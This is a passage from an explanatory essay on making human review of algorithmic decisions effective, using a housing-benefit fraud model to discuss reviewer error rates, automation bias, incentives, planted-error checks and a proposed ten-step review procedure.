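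The fraud model is much easier to improve on near its cut-off. Among claimants who score 0.27, 73 per cent of suspensions are wrong, so the ratio to beat is 27/73, or 0.37, and a coin toss has a ratio of 1. If a missed fraud counts as three wrongful suspensions, as the department's cut-off implies, the ratio to beat triples to 1.11, and the caseworker has to do slightly better than a coin toss. At a score of 0.90, the ratio to beat is 27 by the same calculation. A caseworker with modest skill can therefore do a lot of good just above the cut-off, but he should overturn a very high score only on firm evidence, such as a landlord's confirmation that the claimant never moved.

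### Missing errors and hesitating to object

A reviewer may catch few errors because he can't see them, or because he sees them and doesn't want to object. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates the two. A reviewer's sensitivity is

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

and his criterion is

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Higher sensitivity means that he distinguishes wrong outputs from right ones better. A higher criterion means that he wants more evidence before he objects. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who oversee AI.

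Here are three invented reviewers who each check 1,000 outputs:

| Reviewer | *H* | *F* | *d*′ | *c* | Errors left if 100 were wrong | Errors left if 400 were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, perceptive but reluctant | 0.40 | 0.02 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 78 | 252 |
| Ben, perceptive and quick to object | 0.82 | 0.18 | 1.8 | 0 | 180 | 180 |
| Cal, who can't spot errors | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 285 | 390 |

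Ana and Cal catch the same share of errors but need different help. Cal needs the address history, or training in how to read it. Ana can already tell good outputs from bad ones, and would object more often if objecting were easier. Whether she should object more often depends on how often the model is wrong. Her reluctance works well when the model is wrong 10 per cent of the time, but when it is wrong 40 per cent of the time, Ben does better than she does.

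In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) give a general rule for when a reviewer should object. If all mistakes matter equally and 10 per cent of outputs are wrong, she should object when the evidence she sees is at least nine times as likely to accompany a wrong output as a right one. They also point out that a test scoring only the errors people catch rewards them for objecting indiscriminately.

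An AI recommendation can change how much evidence reviewers need before they say yes, without changing their overall accuracy. In Benk and Miller's *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Those who saw an AI recommendation needed less evidence to say yes than people working alone, and expertise didn't prevent this. People who got tools for exploring the evidence, but no recommendation, needed roughly as much evidence as people working alone. They took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those who got only a recommendation. Needing less evidence wasn't clearly worse here, since people working alone were very cautious and accuracy was similar in all groups. But if a recommendation led caseworkers to conclude that someone is a fraudster on less evidence, they would wrongly accuse more innocent claimants.

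All these measures require someone to know which outputs were wrong. A department can check whether a claimant moved house more easily than it can determine whether a decision was fair. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that EU discrimination law depends more on context and judges' intuition than on statistics, which makes it difficult to show that a system unduly influenced a reviewer.

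### Do human overseers prevent discrimination?

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied this question in an experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked each professional to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

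Some professionals chose alone. Others saw grades from either a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, or a "fair" AI, which used neither. The researchers told them which AI they had and warned that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, and they followed neither very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. But the generic AI still changed the outcome. Professionals working alone favoured women, whereas those using the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. The gender gap disappeared with the fair AI, but the nationality bias remained. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices about equally with and without AI.

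Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias, since most would have earned significantly more by following either AI completely. So reviewers can disagree with a system often and still pass on its bias. The payments may have contributed to this, because they rewarded choosing productive applicants rather than choosing fairly, and the generic AI predicted performance more accurately. Many employers create the same conflict between performance and fairness. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own views on fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

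The centre's longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), recommends such guidance, along with regular checks on the outcomes of decisions people make with AI. For the benefits office, this means checking who loses payments after review as well as whom the model flags.

### Why rare errors are expensive to catch

A better model would make fewer mistakes, so reviewers would have less reason to look for them. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains this problem, which Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call the human-AI contracting paradox. They argue that an organisation might rationally stop checking, delay adopting a better system, or even choose a less reliable one that keeps people attentive.

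The problem is easy to see with a simplified reviewer who cares only about money. He gets a payment *R* for every correct final decision, and careful checking costs him effort worth *k*. Checking changes the result only if the output is wrong and he notices, so it earns him *e* × *H* × *R* on average. He therefore checks only if

*R* > *k*/(*eH*).

Suppose careful review takes effort worth $0.50 per file and catches 80 per cent of errors. To make that effort worthwhile, the payment for accuracy has to exceed $6.25 per file if the model is wrong 10 per cent of the time, $62.50 if it is wrong 1 per cent of the time, and $625 if it is wrong 0.1 per cent of the time. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove that with more elaborate payments for accuracy, the cost may grow more slowly but still has no upper limit as errors become rarer.

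Some experiments fit this account. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés. Recruiters given a better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those given a worse one stayed more alert, according to Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when the AI was confident. But they also gave its predictions too little weight overall, so people can put in less effort without trusting the AI too much.

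Yin and colleagues propose that the organisation plant a known error in a small share of files and pay a bonus to reviewers who catch it. If 5 per cent of files contain a planted error and the bonus is $12.50, a reviewer who checks carefully earns an average of $0.50 per file (0.05 × 0.80 × $12.50). That is enough to compensate for the reviewer's effort, however rarely the model itself is wrong.

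Money may matter less to real reviewers than this suggests. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Performance bonuses had no consistent effect. But when people had to supply the correct figure after flagging an error, they made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. A department should probably remove the extra work of disagreeing before it considers paying people to disagree.

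Even without a bonus, planted errors let the department estimate *H*. But a single caseworker's results would be too uncertain to judge him by. If he catches 20 of 50 planted errors, his true rate could plausibly be from 28 to 54 per cent. The test should also include files that look odd but are correct, such as a genuine house move with a misspelt address, or a caseworker could get a perfect score by objecting to everything.

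### Judging before seeing the score

According to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), public bodies usually show officials the system's assessment first, and the officials then confirm or modify it without ever stating an independent judgment. In Catalonia, a system called RisCanvi predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Officials reportedly disagree with it only 3.2 per cent of the time, although just 18 per cent of the prisoners it classes as high-risk go on to reoffend. Some of that agreement may be reasonable caution, but the procedure gives officials little reason to form their own view.

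In experiments by Agudo and colleagues, people read witness statements and judged whether defendants were guilty, either before or after seeing an AI assessment. When the assessment was wrong, people judged less accurately if they had seen it first. Agudo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on choosing healthier meals. Committing to an answer first made people less likely to follow wrong advice, though some still did.

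People who judge a case before seeing the system's answer can still be influenced by it, because they can change their minds. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who had already made their own estimates moved, on average, about halfway towards the AI's. Time pressure made the effect stronger. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis of 27 people. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, the odds of switching were about 42 per cent lower for each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, after allowing for who was right. Judging first could therefore also make confident caseworkers stick to their own mistakes.

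Caseworkers at the benefits office see only claims that score above 0.25, so they know the model flagged a claim even when its score is hidden. To make the first judgment more independent, the department would have to mix in some unflagged claims. This would take more time, but caseworkers might also find underpayments and other problems that the model never flags.

### Questions that direct attention

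Prompts work better when they tell people where to look. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on AI advisers, found weak and mixed evidence that general warnings about AI mistakes help. Source citations helped people avoid wrong answers, and in one experiment people were better at checking errors after reading where the system tended to fail. Prompting people to reflect can also help. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on predicting diabetes in which explanations with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy.

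Explanations alone are less dependable. Researchers who want the law to require tests of human oversight write in The Parliament Magazine that people in their experiment didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) also reports inconsistent benefits from training and confidence scores.

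Showing people alternative answers may improve accuracy without making them better at catching the system's errors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people an AI model's two most likely answers to questions on which its confidence was low. Accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, mainly because people adopted correct suggestions. They didn't improve significantly when the AI was wrong.

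A useful prompt for the fraud model might be "The last house move raised this score from 0.20 to 0.27. Which document confirms it?" Somebody would have to update such prompts whenever the model changed.

### What a second reviewer adds

A second reviewer isn't automatically an improvement. Take two people who each overturn 40 per cent of wrong outputs and 5 per cent of right ones, working independently on 1,000 outputs of which 100 are wrong:

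| Rule | Errors left |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 105 |
| Two reviewers, and either can overturn | 124 |
| Two reviewers, and both must agree to overturn | 86 |
| Two reviewers, and someone investigates each disagreement and always gets it right | 38 |

If either reviewer can overturn a decision, they catch more errors but also make more mistakes. Investigating disagreements works best because about 134 files, containing 48 of the 100 errors, go to someone with time to call the landlord. That person won't always be right, so 38 is a best case.

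The reviewers also have to be independent. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between people who saw the same AI suggestion can make their work look better than it is. The second caseworker therefore shouldn't see the score or the first decision until she has made her own.

Using an AI model as the second reviewer is cheaper, but it can reject far too many correct outputs. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check recommendations against customer reviews. The models caught nearly every planted error, but the most susceptible one also rejected 58 per cent of correct recommendations, and 96 per cent when a recommendation came with a detailed account of how another AI had supposedly verified it. The added detail barely affected the two most advanced models. If 100 of 1,000 outputs were wrong, a reviewer that caught 99 of those errors and rejected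 58 per cent of the correct outputs would leave 523 errors. The models in the study also always had the evidence of each error in front of them, whereas a reviewer may be unable to detect the false house move from the file.

### Reasons, owners and plain wording

In the benefits office, the caseworker has to justify only the suggestions he declines, which can stop him from overriding even those he is sure are wrong. If accepting a suggestion required an equally long reason, he would no longer save work by following the model. Beck and colleagues' results support removing the one-sided burden, but they didn't test requiring reasons for both choices. Caseworkers might just type "checked" every time. A short field for recording which document the caseworker looked at would at least give an auditor something to verify.

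A named owner should be responsible for the choices the caseworker can't change. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns against adding a human to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. If the caseworker thinks 0.25 is too harsh, he needs to know which manager can raise it. The manager should have to answer him. Otherwise, he can object only by quietly overriding the system on individual claims.

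The screen and the letter should name that manager too, and say what the model is for: "The head of benefits set the cut-off at 0.25 to find possible fraud." This takes almost no effort and should make people less likely to mistake the cut-off for the model's own judgment, though nobody has shown that it leads caseworkers to catch more errors or claimants to appeal more often.

Hardly any of these remedies has been tested against agent framing:

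| Remedy | Evidence that it helps | Main cost | Tested with agent framing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging first | Several experiments | Time, and unflagged claims in the queue | No |
| Prompts for reflection | Some experiments, mostly for specific prompts | Time and upkeep | No |
| Planted errors | Mainly theory | Preparing files and keeping them away from real payments | No |
| Independent second reviewer | Mainly arithmetic | A second reading | Partly |
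| Reasons for accepting and overriding | Indirect | A little time per file | No |
| Named owner | Argument only | A manager's time | No |
| Wording that says who set the cut-off | Argument only | Very little | No |

The organisation-chart experiment is the partial exception. Some managers in it asked for another reviewer more often when the AI was an "employee", but no second reviewer then checked the documents. The closest experiments that Blanchard and colleagues list varied a chatbot's politeness or whether it expressed doubt in the first person. Neither tested whether a review procedure could offset the effect.

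It is probably safest for caseworkers to make their own judgment before they see the system's output, because they can't defer to output they haven't seen, whether the system is called "Casey" or "the screening software". The department could also test whether the name matters by using "Casey" in only half of its teams, planting errors in the output, and comparing how many each half catches.

### A procedure for the housing benefit

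The department could combine these remedies as follows:

1. Before using the model, the head of benefits publishes its purpose, the cut-off and the ratio of harms that the cut-off implies. The city council votes on the plan, in line with Green's proposal for institutional oversight.
2. Payments continue until a caseworker decides to stop them. A flag alone changes nothing.
3. The caseworker first sees the file without the score, in a queue where one claim in five is unflagged. He compares the record with the documents and notes whether he would suspend payment.
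4. The screen then shows the score, the cut-off and the entries that raised the score most. He checks those entries, by telephone if necessary.
5. He decides, and records what he checked whether or not he follows the model.
6. If he wants to suspend payment, a colleague reads the file without seeing the score or his decision. A senior caseworker investigates if they disagree.
7. The letter names the person responsible and gives the score, the cut-off, the facts behind the decision, a telephone number and the deadline for an appeal.
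8. If the claimant appeals, payments resume while someone who had no part in the decision reviews the original documents and anything she adds. She can still go to a tribunal afterwards.
9. If a fact turns out to be false, the department corrects it, runs the model again and tells every office that received the old score.
10. Each month, an analyst estimates *H* and *F* from planted errors and a random sample of real files, and reports them to the head of benefits with the results of appeals. The department doesn't record a suspension as confirmed fraud just because nobody challenged it.

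The woman who scored 0.27 would probably never get a letter. At step 3 the caseworker would see that her record listed a house move but her tenancy agreement was for the same address as before. He would delete the move, her score from the model would fall to 0.20, and her payments would continue.

Suppose instead that the tenancy agreement is missing and the landlord doesn't answer the phone, so both caseworkers agree to suspend her payments. The letter would say, "Our records show that you moved house in March, and we could not confirm your address." She wouldn't need to understand the model to reply that she hadn't moved. She could send an old electricity bill and would have her rent money while someone checked it.

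This would take much more staff time than the current review, which takes 25 hours for 1,000 claims. If the model flags 1,000 claims a week, the queue contains 1,250 files, which would take about 208 hours to review at ten minutes each. If 300 of them need a second reading and 60 need an hour's investigation, the total rises to about 318 hours, or nearly nine full-time jobs, before any appeals.

If the department can't afford this, it can raise the cut-off so the model flags fewer claims. It would miss some fraud, but caseworkers would still have time to call the landlord.
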